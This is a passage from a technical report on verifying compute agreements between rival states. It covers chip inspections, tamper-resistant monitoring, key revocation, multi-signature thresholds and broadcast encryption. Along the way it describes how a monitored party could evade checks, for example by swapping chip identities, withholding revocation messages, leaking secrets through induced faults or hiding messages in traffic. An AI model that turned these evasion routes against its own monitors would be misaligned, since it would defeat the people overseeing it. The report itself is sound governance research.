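The remedy is to keep sampling from the original 100,000 chips and to count any chip State B cannot produce as a failed inspection. The 1,000 missing chips are then 1% of the list again, and 299 inspections give a 95% chance of choosing at least one of them. But chips do fail, so State B needs a way to prove that a loss is genuine. Aarne and Petrie propose sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. Baker and colleagues would verify the location and owner of randomly sampled chips from manufacture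 until destruction.

The facility has to be sure it is destroying the right chip. State B might put the identity markings of an altered chip on a dead one and send that instead. Tee and Happel's fingerprint could not detect the swap, because a dead chip cannot run the program. The facility would need markings that are very hard to transfer, or records of each chip's physical structure.

Some chips will also burn or disappear in transit, and any allowance for such losses gives State B room to cheat. An allowance of 0.1% would let it hide 100 chips a year. That is too few to train a frontier model, but enough for a laboratory to practise attacks or steal weights.

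### Why a covert adversary might hold back

State A may need far less than a 95% chance of detection. The cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell have described what it takes to deter a covert adversary. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety non-profit, applies their idea to AI chips. Cheating is not worthwhile if the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught is greater than the expected gain.

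If State B would lose ten times as much from exposure as it hopes to gain, any chance of detection above 10% should deter it. If 1% of the chips are altered, 11 random inspections are enough to exceed 10%, whereas a 95% chance of detection requires 299. The risk to State B also grows over time. If State A had an independent 10% chance of detecting the programme each month, it would have a 72% chance of detecting it within a year.

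There are reasons to be less confident in these numbers. State B can buy or build a copy of the monitoring system and practice on it in secret until an attack works reliably. Cankaya acknowledges this and answers that the attack would have to get past every layer of monitoring at once, on every attempt. State B's leaders might also value the gain far more than State A assumes. If they thought a secret AI project would decide a war, even certain detection might not deter them.

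An overt adversary has already accepted the consequences of getting caught, so a higher chance of detection does not deter it further. A state can also change from one kind of adversary to the other. State B might act covertly for two years while it alters 5,000 chips, then openly leave the agreement once the chips are ready. Detection would be valuable to State A during those two years, but afterwards it would only reveal what State B was no longer trying to hide.

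### False alarms and blame

The inspection formula also gives the chance of a false alarm. If one seal in a thousand breaks by accident, a round of 299 inspections has a 26% chance of finding at least one broken seal even if State B has done nothing wrong.

Cankaya calls the resulting difficulty the attribution problem. When a hash fails to match, the cause might be cheating, a mistake in the checking software or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. State B has less to fear from detection if it can always blame a malfunction, but the agreement will soon collapse if State A treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what its ordinary errors look like, and agreeing on steps in which State B discloses progressively more until both sides can tell whether the cause was error or malice. The paper does not specify those steps, partly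 because they are a political matter.

The amount of proof State A should need depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suspending trust in one chip is easy to reverse, so a single unexplained anomaly in that chip should be enough: a missed "all OK" message, a broken seal, or an answer that arrives too slowly for the chip to be where State B says it is. A suspicious power reading usually covers a whole rack or building, so it justifies an inspection but does not identify a chip to suspend.

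Permanent revocation should require evidence with no plausible innocent explanation. Two signed answers that could not both have come from one chip would qualify, and so would a laboratory examination in which experts from both states agree that someone opened the enclosure. Contradictory signed answers are especially useful because any third party can check them without trusting State A. State B's failure to produce a suspended chip by an agreed date should also be enough, because otherwise State B could leave the question open forever. An intelligence report that State A will not show to anyone should not be enough by itself, although it could justify a suspension and a demand to see the chip.

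State A can revoke a compromised key without knowing who compromised it. A leaked device key is worthless as evidence whether State B's government, a rogue employee or a third country extracted it. Punishing State B, however, requires attribution. Keeping the two decisions separate would let State A revoke the key quickly while the argument about blame continues.

### The case against relying on keys alone

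Much of this evidence depends on keys inside hardware that State B holds, and some researchers think agreements between rivals should not depend on those keys alone. Baker and colleagues expect that, without a major effort, security features built into AI chips will have irreparable flaws that let owners bypass them. Millions of chips might then need replacing, and they calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They propose six largely independent layers of verification: on-chip features, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence.

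Four independent layers that each miss half of all violations would together miss about 6%. The benefit shrinks if one failure can defeat several of them, for example if State B bribes the guards who protect both the power meters and the network taps.

Cankaya's design goes further and does not rely on seals or on-chip signing keys as the only defence anywhere. It works roughly as follows:

1. Guards, cameras and inspections control access to the data centre, so that State B's AI servers can communicate with the outside only through monitored cables.
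2. A network tap, a simple device with no software to hack, hashes all the traffic on those cables. State A receives only the hashes. State B keeps the traffic itself and recalculates the hashes to make sure that the tap is not leaking its secrets.
3. State A later picks hashes at random, and State B has to supply the matching traffic to a sealed checking room inside its own data centre.
4. At least three computers from different suppliers, one trusted by State A, one by State B and one by a third party, repeat the original computation and check it against the rules. Nothing leaves the room unless their results agree.

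State B fails the check if it cannot supply the traffic or if the traffic does not match its hash. This rule closes the same loophole as counting a missing chip as a failed inspection. A disagreement between the computers leads to an investigation. State A could exploit this by having its computer cause faults on purpose, each of which would leak one bit of secret information. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults.

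The design could use existing AI chips and, in principle, parts already on the market. Cankaya wants deployment to take weeks or months and to cost less than 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. For State B's 100,000 chips, at $30,000 each, that would be less than $300 million, ideally less than $30 million. Nobody has built the system yet, and important parts are missing, including a hardwired version of the filter that would stop State B from hiding messages in ordinary network traffic. Baker and colleagues also expect the off-chip layers to remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress, and small margins of error might require a sensor or tap for every chip.

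Random checking needs little computing power. Cankaya also considers replacing the sealed room with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation is correct without revealing the data. In one calculation, a fleet of 200,000 GPUs answers 17 billion requests a day with a small language model, and 100 GPUs produce proofs for about 11,000 of them. If every proof succeeds, State A can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. That is an impressive result for so little hardware, but it would still allow almost 4.8 million forbidden requests a day.

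A more basic limitation of off-chip monitoring is that it cannot stop an overt adversary. Cankaya's design assumes that State B wants to stay hidden. If State B expels the guards and cuts the taps, the hashes stop arriving and State A knows at once that something is wrong, but all 100,000 chips keep running. Baker and colleagues describe sealed servers that would combine outside monitoring with a lock that stops forbidden work. The lock would again depend on hardware in State B's possession, and State A might abuse it, but it could stop any chips that State B had not yet altered.

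## Revoking an auditor's or regulator's key

Suppose an auditor searches the public log and finds a signature it never made, on a data file it has never seen. Somebody else is signing with its key. The auditor needs a new key, and everyone who accepts the old one has to stop. State A will stop as soon as it finds out, because it wants to know which signatures are worthless. State B's chips check the regulator's signatures on licences and may check auditors' signatures on data, but they are harder to reach because State B controls every message they receive.

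### From a stolen key to a new one

Somebody must have the authority to say which keys are valid. Usually it is the holder of a root key, which signs the certificates for all the other keys. Assume that a joint office of the two states keeps the root key offline, on a computer that never connects to a network. Replacing the auditor's key would then take four steps:

1. State A suspends the old key and accepts no new statements signed with it.
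2. The joint office publishes a revocation, signed with the root key. It gives the certificate's serial number and the last date on which the auditor is sure that nobody else could use the key.
3. The auditor generates a new key pair on clean equipment. The office confirms in person that it is dealing with the auditor, then signs a certificate for the new public key.
4. State A and the auditor re-examine the statements that carry the old key's signature.

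Suspending a key should be easy. A request signed with the suspect key could be enough, since only the auditor or a thief could have sent it, and nobody should trust the key in either case.

The root, not the old key, has to authorize the new key. In August 2008 an intruder broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux. Fedora sent its users a new key in a package signed with the old one. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) calls this method insecure. An intruder who had the old key could have sent out a "new key" in the same way.

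The auditor also has to find out how the thief got in, because a new key in the same compromised office would be no safer than the old one. At around the same time, an attacker reached a signing system at Red Hat, another Linux company, and signed malicious versions of a remote log-in program. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe in special hardware. Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key, because recipients cannot tell the difference.

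Re-examination is difficult because an auditor can easily prove that it signed something but can't easily prove that it didn't. Petrie and Aarne think that proving an approver had not signed an update would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device containing the private key. A signing device that counts its signatures would help. If the auditor's device has made 412 signatures and the log contains 415, at least three came from a copy of the key. The auditor should be able to identify them from its files.

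### DigiNotar

The best-documented failure of this process happened at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Certificate authorities sign the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. According to *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by the security firm Fox-IT, which investigated the breach, an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. Staff found 128 false certificates during a routine check on 19 July and revoked them at once. Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), records that they revoked another 129 on 21 July and 75 more on 27 July. By the end of the month, the company thought it had contained the intrusion.

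DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's websites. The intruder had created it on 10 July, but its serial number did not appear in DigiNotar's records, so nobody there knew to revoke it. In August somebody used the certificate to intercept traffic between Google and users in Iran. DigiNotar revoked it on the evening of 29 August, 50 days after its creation, when its contents had already appeared on a public forum. By then DigiNotar's status server had received queries about it from almost 300,000 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran.

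Browsers sent that server a certificate's serial number to check whether the certificate was still valid. The server only checked whether DigiNotar had revoked the certificate, so it normally answered "good" even for numbers it had no record of. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the answer for unknown numbers to "revoked". State A could avoid DigiNotar's original mistake by keeping a list of every certificate the joint office has issued and rejecting any that is not on it.

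DigiNotar might not have survived even with a complete list of the false certificates. The intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed its certificate authorities and had deleted or altered records on them. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others. The software may also have been able to produce a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one, so revoking by serial number could not reliably separate the two. The rules of the web's certificate system therefore required revoking every certificate the affected authorities had issued, though most were presumably genuine.

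*Operation Black Tulip*, a paper by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, criticises DigiNotar, which went bankrupt after the attack, for not immediately reporting it to its customers or the government. An auditor whose business depends on its reputation would have the same reason to keep quiet, so the duty to report a suspected key theft should have a short deadline and a penalty for missing it.

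### Lists, online checks and short-lived certificates

The joint office has three common ways to let the people who rely on a key know that it has been revoked. The office can publish a signed list of revoked certificates at regular intervals. It can run a server that reports the status of individual certificates, as DigiNotar did. Or it can issue certificates that last only a few days and refuse to renew the one for the stolen key.

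| Method | Freshness | Bandwidth | Use at air-gapped sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | As old as the last list received | One download per interval; the list grows with each revocation | Good, if somebody carries in each new list |
| Online status check | Nearly immediate | A small request and answer for each check | Poor; needs a connection, or somebody to carry in recent signed answers |
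| Short-lived certificate | The old key works until its certificate expires | One new certificate per signer per period | Good, if new certificates arrive before the old ones expire |

Bandwidth is a concern on the web but would hardly matter for an agreement with a few hundred auditors. Samuel and colleagues built a prototype for the Python programming language's software library that gave each of more than 8,000 projects its own signing authority. The signed file listing the current state of every project was about 1.5 megabytes, or 460 kilobytes compressed. Sending a compressed file of that size to each of State B's 100,000 chips would take 46 gigabytes in total, and only one copy would have to enter the data centre.

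Online checks also leak information. If a chip checked an auditor's certificate with an outside server whenever it loaded a file, the server's operator could see when State B was loading data and whose audits it relied on. Downloading a revocation list reveals much less, because everyone downloads the same one.

An attacker who can block messages can defeat revocation lists and online status checks if the recipient accepts a certificate when it gets no response. Web browsers have often done this, since rejecting the certificate would have made many websites unreachable whenever a status server failed. Short-lived certificates have the opposite default, because the recipient stops accepting the key unless a new certificate arrives.

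The web's experience after Heartbleed is another reason to prefer expiry. Heartbleed was a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software that became public in April 2014 and let attackers read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its private key. Website operators had to install a patch, obtain a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate. Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014) tracked the certificates of popular websites and found that, after three weeks, operators had replaced fewer than 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked fewer than 13%. Revocations fell sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement.

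Heartbleed is a somewhat pessimistic precedent, because thousands of separate operators had to act, whereas one joint office could revoke a key for everyone. But the office would need staff who could reach an offline root key on weekends.

The web has since moved towards short-lived certificates. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, the standards body of certificate authorities and browser makers, voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website's certificate in stages from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit certificate authority, shut down its online status checks in August 2025 and has introduced certificates that last about six days.

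Combining one-week certificates with a revocation list for emergencies seems sensible for State A. The list takes effect quickly once it arrives, and if it doesn't arrive, the certificate still expires within a week, which limits the damage.

### When the news has to reach a chip

State A wants to know about revocations and can complain if the lists stop coming. But a chip in State B's data centre receives only what State B lets through. If State B has stolen the regulator's licence-signing key, it will not deliver the message revoking that key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) makes the same point about turning chips off, stating that an "off" signal cannot be reliably sent to a physically shielded chip in an unknown location with no internet connection.

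The remedy is to certify the regulator's key only for a limited time. Suppose the chip permanently stores the root's public key and accepts a licence only if it comes with an unexpired certificate for the regulator's key. State B would otherwise withhold the new certificate, but its chips will stop if it doesn't deliver one when the old one expires. The joint office issues the new certificate for the regulator's new key, so the stolen key is useless once the old certificate expires.

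The chip must also limit what a thief can sign before the certificate expires. If the certificate lasts 30 days and the thief signs a 90-day licence on the last day, the licence will keep chips running for almost three months after the certificate expires. The chip should therefore refuse any licence that outlasts the signing key's certificate.

#### Clocks and counters

Expiry works only if State B cannot control the chip's clock. Samuel and colleagues warn that an attacker who can change a system's clock may prevent the system from detecting that a signed file has expired. A governed chip would need a clock inside the secure enclosure, with a battery to keep it running when State B turns the power off.

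Petrie and Aarne suggest a cycle counter as an alternative to a clock. It measures how much the chip has run, so it needs no source of time. They point out that an owner could leave a chip idle to save up its allowance. This would seriously weaken revocation, because if a certificate were valid for a certain number of cycles, a chip that State B had kept in storage could still accept a stolen key years after the theft.

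In Petrie's design, the chip generates a new random number for each licence request, and the licence must contain that number. This prevents State B from reusing an old licence, but anyone with the regulator's private key can still sign a new one for any number the chip produces.

The chip can also apply rollback protection to its list of valid signers by storing the latest list's version number. Once it has accepted list 8, which omits the stolen key, it will never go back to list 7. But if State B never delivers list 8, the chip will stay on list 7 until that list expires.

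The stored number has to survive a loss of power and resist attempts to reset it. It could be stored in antifuses, circuit elements that a chip can write once and never erase. Petrie proposes them for counting licences and calculates that 2,000 would be enough for daily licences over five years. Writing an antifuse requires a high voltage from outside the security circuit, and an attacker might disable that supply. A chip that relied on antifuses would therefore have to stop operating if it could not confirm that the number had changed.

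#### Keys built into the circuit

Petrie would build the regulator's public keys into the chip's circuits so that nobody could load the wrong key, by accident or on purpose. But nobody could replace a stolen key either. If the regulator stopped using the stolen key, chips that depended on it would get no more legitimate licences, while the thief could still license them.

The paper proposes limiting the damage in advance by requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence, keeping their keys in certified security hardware, and using different keys for different batches of chips. If State B's chips came in ten equal batches, the theft of one batch's key would free 10,000 of them.

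It seems better to build only the root's public key into the chip and have the root certify licence-signing keys for short periods. The regulator's key has to sign licences constantly, so thieves have many more chances to steal it than to steal a root key kept in a vault.

### Keeping the most dangerous keys offline

Short-lived certificates and frequent revocation lists also create a risk, because a key that signs every day usually sits on a computer connected to a network. DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware module that needed a smartcard to activate them. But some servers signed revocation lists automatically, which is possible only while a key is active. The same key could also sign certificates, so this automatic signing may have given the intruder an opportunity to issue false ones.

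Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework, usually called TUF, to avoid this kind of dependence on one key. It distributes software updates and divides authority among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role signs the list of valid keys for every role, including its own. Its keys stay offline and sign rarely.
- The targets role signs the list of genuine updates.
- The release role, which the current specification calls "snapshot", signs a list of the latest versions of the other files.
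- The timestamp role frequently signs a short statement that identifies the latest release file. The statement expires soon, perhaps after a day or two.

A computer checks the whole chain before it installs anything. The table shows what happens if a thief steals enough keys to sign for a role and can also intercept the computer's requests.

| Roles the thief can sign for | What the thief can do |
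|---|---|
| Targets only | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp only | Hide new updates until another role's file expires |
| Timestamp and release | Hide updates, or combine files from different versions |
| Timestamp, release and targets | Install malicious software |
| Root | Install malicious software and replace everyone else's keys |

The timestamp key is the easiest to steal because it has to be online, but it is also the least useful to a thief. If keys for any role other than root are stolen, the root role signs a new list without them. Uptane, a standard for updating the computers in vehicles, uses a version of the same scheme, in which the root role also distributes and revokes the other roles' keys.

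The root role can replace its own keys too, as long as a thief has fewer of them than are needed to sign. The new root file must carry enough signatures from the old keys and enough from the new ones. The files have consecutive numbers, so a device that has missed several changes can work through them in order. If a thief has enough root keys to sign alone, recovery has to happen outside the system, and The Update Framework's specification calls safe recovery "nearly impossible".

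#### TUF on a governed chip

TUF is designed for a computer whose user wants the updates and an attacker who is somewhere on the network. When a file has expired, the software stops the update and reports a possible attack. On State B's chip, that report would go to the attacker, so a governed chip would have to stop or slow down when a file expires.

How long State B could conceal a revocation depends on whether the release file lists the root file. In the original 2010 design, the timestamp statement identified the latest release file, which identified the latest root file, so a chip that received a fresh timestamp would detect that a new list of keys existed and could require a copy. In the current specification, the release file no longer lists the root file, so an attacker can withhold a new root file until the old one expires. Samuel and colleagues thought a root file lifetime of several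 years could be reasonable, partly because each use of the root keys exposes them to theft.

For governed chips, the older arrangement looks safer. If the timestamp statement expired after a week, State B could use a stolen licence key for about a week after the key was revoked, unless it had also stolen the timestamp key. Under the current arrangement with a three-year root file, it might be able to use the licence key for up to three years.

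### A fixed number of key slots

Some chips cannot store new signers' keys. *Key Revocation of Code Signing Public Keys*, a guide from the chip manufacturer Microchip, describes a common arrangement for devices without a network connection. The manufacturer writes several public keys into permanent memory, next to a table that only the chip's start-up code can change. Revoking a key means marking it as invalid in the table, after which the chip accepts only signatures that match the remaining keys. Once every key has been revoked, the chip cannot be given a replacement.

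If each of the five approvers had four slots, each could lose three keys and still sign updates with the fourth. The public keys may need a lot of memory, especially if they have to resist future quantum computers. A public key for ML-DSA-87, a signature scheme designed to resist such computers, takes 2,592 bytes, while the type of conventional key Microchip uses for comparison takes 133. Twenty ML-DSA-87 keys would need almost 52 kilobytes of protected memory. The chip could instead store a 32-byte hash of each key, or 640 bytes in all. Each update would then include the full public key, and the chip would check it against the hash.

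Spare keys help only if one theft does not expose all of them. An approver should store the private halves of its spares in different places and ideally generate them with different software. Flaws in key-generation software have made thousands of keys guessable, and four spares from the same faulty program would all be guessable too.

Slots also do not remove the need to get a message to the chip. The start-up code marks a key as invalid only after it receives a valid instruction to do so, and State B can withhold that instruction unless the chip stops working without it.

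### How many keys it takes to forge or block an update

Requiring several signatures prevents someone who steals a single key from forging an update. If a chip accepts an update with *k* valid signatures from *n* authorised signers, a forger needs *k* keys. Blocking an update takes *n* − *k* + 1 signers, because their refusal leaves fewer than *k* to sign. With *n* fixed, raising *k* by one therefore means that forgery takes one more key and blocking takes one fewer signer.

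| Rule with five approvers | Keys needed to forge | Refusals needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

The choice among these rules is mainly political, but theft and revocation change the numbers after the states have agreed on them. Under a 4-of-5 rule, a thief with one approver's key needs only three more. Revoking the stolen key removes that advantage. But if nobody replaces it, the chip still requires signatures from all four remaining signers, so any one of them can block every update.

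This could give State B a reason to steal another approver's key even if it never intended to use the key. As one of the five approvers, State B normally needs a partner to block a repair to its own chips. If it let the others discover the theft and they revoked the key without replacing it, State B could block the repair alone. After a second such revocation, only three approvers would be left, and the chips could never accept another update, including one that added new approvers.

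The approvers could lower the requirement to three of four, so that blocking again takes two refusals. Forging would then take three keys instead of four, and State B already has one. They would do better to replace the stolen key in the same signed message that revokes it, because that restores the original numbers.

Four signatures are enough to authorise the replacement, so State B should not be able to block it. The approver whose key was stolen still has a copy and can sign with it one last time, together with the three approvers other than State B.

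If the approver has lost the key altogether, for example in a fire, only four keys remain, and State B holds one of them and could refuse to sign the replacement. A lost key may therefore be more damaging than a stolen one. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, although each is another target for thieves. Under a 5-of-5 rule, the loss of a single key without a backup would end all updates.

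Thresholds are very effective against independent thefts. If each of five keys had a 5% chance of theft in a given year, there would be a 23% chance of losing at least one, but only about a 1 in 33,000 chance of losing four or more. These figures are illustrative, and Samuel and colleagues say that the probability of a key's compromise is difficult to determine. A flaw in equipment that all five approvers used would also make the thefts correlated. Undetected thefts accumulate over time, but if the approvers replaced all their keys every year, a thief would have to start again each year.

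### Signatures from before the theft

The joint office has stopped the auditor's old key from signing anything new, but State A still has a year's worth of statements signed with it. State A could void all of them or keep those the auditor can prove are genuine.

Voiding every signature made with the key is right when nobody can establish what happened, as at DigiNotar. But it can also make honest work unverifiable, because State B may have trained models on data whose only proof of origin is the auditor's signature.

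To keep some of the statements, State A needs evidence of when the auditor signed them. The date written in a statement is not enough, because a thief can write any date. The public log could supply this evidence if State A regularly saved a hash of the log's contents. Petrie and Aarne mention using a public blockchain to show that a data file existed at a certain time, and it could do the same for a signature.

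State A also needs to know when the key was last safe. Suppose the auditor signed 400 statements during the year and discovered the theft on 20 May. On 1 March, the counter in the auditor's signing device had matched the 310 entries in the log, and the auditor's own files had accounted for each entry. State A can keep those 310 statements even if the thief already had a copy of the key, because none of them were signed with the copy. It needs to re-examine the other 90. If nobody had compared the counter with the log during the year, State A might need to re-examine all 400.

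Some statements are easier to replace than others. If a data file still exists, the auditor can read it again and sign the same hash with its new key. But it cannot now inspect a chip as it was last spring. Inspectors could examine the chip today, and an intact seal would be some evidence of its past condition, but otherwise State A would have to treat that condition as unknown.

State B may want State A to void some statements, such as an inspection report that found an altered chip. Voided findings against State B should therefore still count as reasons for a new inspection. Auditors can abuse revocation too. An auditor that took a bribe to approve forbidden data might later claim that a thief signed the approval. A signature counter that matched the log would make the claim less believable, though somebody could still have broken into the device.

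Automated audits allow a simpler rule. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running checks such as security scans inside confidential-computing hardware, which would sign a certificate linking the hash of a program's source code to the result. If a vulnerability leads the manufacturer to revoke the hardware's firmware version, every certificate issued under that version fails. The developer has to rerun the audit on repaired hardware to get a new one.

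This rule voids everything, whatever the date, but the computer can redo the work. Imamura also applies it to certificates showing that a program came from particular source code. The developer then rebuilds the program and, if the result differs from the running version, has to install the new one. A reproducible build avoids the reinstallation because it always produces exactly the same program from the same source.

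The rule would be much less practical for a certificate showing how much computation went into training a frontier model, because rerunning the training could take months on thousands of chips. State A might instead accept older certificates with reliable dates and recompute randomly chosen parts of the training run, as in Cankaya's design. State B would need to have saved the data for this.

Reissuing certificates also helps only if the repaired hardware can be trusted. After Shen and Qin's attack on AMD's Milan processors, a new certificate from an affected machine could be as false as the old one.

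## Withdrawing trust from a compromised chip

Suppose State A learns which 500 of State B's chips have compromised device keys. It can immediately remove them from its list of acceptable chips, without State B's cooperation and without sending the chips anything. Revocation is therefore the fastest of the responses, but also the mildest, because the chips keep computing exactly as before. It only changes how others treat them. State A rejects their attestations, other chips can refuse to exchange data with them, and the owners of AI models can refuse to send them weights.

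A revocation list is small. If State A identifies each chip by a 32-byte hash of its public key, a list of 10,000 revoked chips takes up 320 kilobytes, and a list of all 100,000 chips takes up 3.2 megabytes. State A can therefore list the good chips instead of the revoked ones. Such a list also blocks unregistered keys, which matters a great deal if somebody learns to make new ones.

### What other parties can refuse

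Once State A rejects a chip's attestations, State B can no longer use that chip to prove anything to State A. To show that a training run stayed within the agreed limits, State B has to do the run on other chips.

Model owners can make the release of weights depend on attestation. In the arrangement NVIDIA documents for confidential containers, a verifier checks the chip's evidence and releases a secret, such as the key to an encrypted file, only if the evidence passes. Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), who propose a general-purpose verifier in *TrustMee*, assume that nobody can make the chip's attestation mechanism sign false claims. An extracted device key breaks that assumption. Revocation stops further releases only once the model owner learns of it, and State B keeps any weights the owner sent before then. State B also needs nobody's permission to run models it trained itself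 or downloaded from the internet.

The other chips' refusal is potentially the most useful of the three, because large training runs need thousands of chips working together. Petrie and Aarne describe how governed chips could form an encrypted cluster. In shortened form:

1. The operator declares which chips will send data to which, giving each chip's unique ID.
2. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it will send to. It either asks an outside governance system, which can approve or refuse, or consults a table stored on site.
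3. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data, encrypts that key with each recipient's public key and sends it to them.
4. The recipients decrypt the session key, may check that they have approval to deal with the sender, and use the key to read the incoming data.

Step 2 is the natural place to exclude a revoked chip. If the lookup returns no public key for it, no honest chip will send it a session key. If the lookup uses an outside system, revocation takes effect the next time someone forms a cluster. If it uses a local table, State B controls whether updates arrive, so the table needs an expiry date for the same reason as a list of signers.

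A compromised chip is harder to deal with once it is in a cluster. AI workloads often send the same data to many chips, so each sender in this design uses one session key for all its recipients. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a single compromised chip could therefore read or forge the traffic of every chip that sends to it. They suggest that senders occasionally use their private keys to sign a hash of what they have sent, which would expose forgeries but not eavesdropping. A compromised chip still has the old session keys after its credentials are revoked, so the remaining chips would have to form the cluster again with new keys, and a regulator would need a way to enforce this.

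### What the revoked chips can still do

State B's 500 chips may be able to form their own cluster. If State B has only copied their keys, their guarantee processors still enforce the rules and block connections to revoked chips. If it has also bypassed the enforcement logic, the chips will connect to any device. The table assumes this worse case, and that the compromised chips work about as efficiently as those in the original runs. Petrie and Aarne supply the figures for the first two rows, and the third is a hypothetical run on a cluster of today's size.

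| Job | Chip-days | Time on 500 chips | Time on 5,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training DeepSeek-V3 (2,048 H800s for 56 days) | 114,688 | 229 days | 23 days |
| 54 days of training Llama 3 405B (16,000 H100s) | 864,000 | 4.7 years | 173 days |
| A 90-day run on 100,000 H100s | 9,000,000 | 49 years | 4.9 years |

Excluding altered chips from honest clusters seriously handicaps State B's frontier training, at least while it has altered only a few per cent of its chips, but does not prevent training altogether. With 500 chips and eight months, State B could repeat a run that produced a leading Chinese model at the end of 2024, and algorithms have improved since then.

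Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, or 671 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine chips could just hold the model. With 16 chips per copy to leave working room, 500 chips could run 31 copies at once. A single unlinked chip could run a model of up to perhaps 70 billion parameters. If the agreement is meant to stop State B from using a dangerous model it already has, withdrawing trust from the chips does very little.

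### One key per chip, per batch or for everyone

Revoking a key affects more honest users when more chips share it. A verifier cannot tell which of those chips made a signature, so it has to reject signatures from all of them or none.

| Arrangement for 100,000 chips | Other chips forced out by one extraction |
|---|---|
| A unique key in each chip | 0 |
| 1,000 batches of 100 chips | 99 |
| 10 batches of 10,000 chips | 9,999 |
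| One key for all | 99,999 |

Small batches seem a tolerable compromise only while few keys have been extracted. If State B took keys from 500 chips at random, they would include chips from about 394 of the 1,000 small batches, and revoking those batches would exclude about 39,400 chips. With ten large batches, the 500 would almost certainly include chips from all ten.

State B could also exploit batches that cross borders to get another country's chips rejected. It could extract a key from one of its own chips and let the extraction become known. State A would then have to choose between rejecting an ally's untampered chips from the same batch and accepting a key that it knows State B has.

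Unique keys seem clearly better than shared keys for governed chips. The usual argument for shared keys is privacy, since a unique key lets every verifier recognise the device. That is a good reason to use them in phones, but State A wants to recognise each governed chip anyway to keep its register. The chip should generate its own private key so that no factory database contains a copy.

### Sending a new key to every chip but the revoked ones

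A regulator may want to send a secret, such as a new key needed to join any cluster, to every chip it still trusts. Broadcast encryption does this with a single message that anyone can receive but revoked chips cannot decrypt.

*Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2002) describes the best-known method. A stateless receiver works only from its original keys and the current message. In a document for the Internet Research Task Force, Lotspiech gives the example of a disc player, which is not constantly online and whose "transmission" is whatever disc is in the tray. An isolated chip in State B's data centre is in much the same position.

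The method places the devices at the ends of a branching tree. Here is one for eight chips:

```
                root
            /          \
          L              R
        /   \          /   \
      L1     L2      R1     R2
     /  \   /  \    /  \   /  \
    1    2 3    4  5    6 7    8
```

Each group of chips that can receive a message consists of all the chips under one node of the tree, except those under a second node further down. For instance, "L except 3" contains chips 1, 2 and 4. Each group has its own key. To revoke some chips, the sender divides all the others into as few groups as possible and encrypts the new cluster key once for each group.

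Suppose chips 3 and 6 are compromised. Two groups cover the other chips: "L except 3" and "R except 6". The sender encrypts the cluster key once for each group, and chips 3 and 6 can read neither copy. If chips 2 and 3 are compromised instead, the sender needs three groups: "L1 except 2", which contains only chip 1, "L2 except 3", which contains only chip 4, and "root except L", which contains chips 5 to 8. In general, *r* revoked chips need at most 2*r* − 1 encryptions, however many chips there are in total.

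Each chip needs the keys of all the groups it belongs to, but there are far too many to store separately. Naor and colleagues solve this by deriving keys from labels. For each node, the sender picks a random label and runs it through a one-way function to get labels for the two nodes below, then repeats this down the tree. The key for "L except 3" comes from the label that this process gives chip 3 when it starts from L. Chip 1 receives the label for L2, from which it can calculate the label for 3. Chip 4 receives the label for 3 directly. Chip 3 receives only the labels for L1 and 4, the branches leading away from its own path. Because the function can't be reversed, chip 3 can't use these to calculate the label for 3, which it would need to derive the key.

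With *N* chips, each chip stores ½(log₂*N*)² + ½log₂*N* + 1 labels, or seven in the eight-chip tree. State B's 100,000 chips need a tree with 131,072 places, the next power of two, so each chip stores 154 labels, or about 5 kilobytes at 32 bytes a label. Bhattacherjee and Sarkar, in *An Analysis of the Naor-Naor-Lotspiech Subset Difference Algorithm*, show how to drop the power-of-two requirement, which saves a good deal of transmission in some applications.

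Revoking 500 chips would then take at most 999 encryptions, or about 32 kilobytes for a 32-byte cluster key, plus a little to identify the groups. A simpler method from the same paper by Naor and colleagues uses only whole branches of the tree as groups. Each chip stores only 18 keys, but the method needs up to *r* log(*N*/*r*) encryptions, according to *On the Security of Group Communication Schemes* (2020), which is about 4,000 in this case. With the first method, a single encryption can exclude 512 compromised chips if they fill exactly one branch, so it would make sense to put chips for the same data centre next to each other in the tree.

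#### Whether governed chips need it

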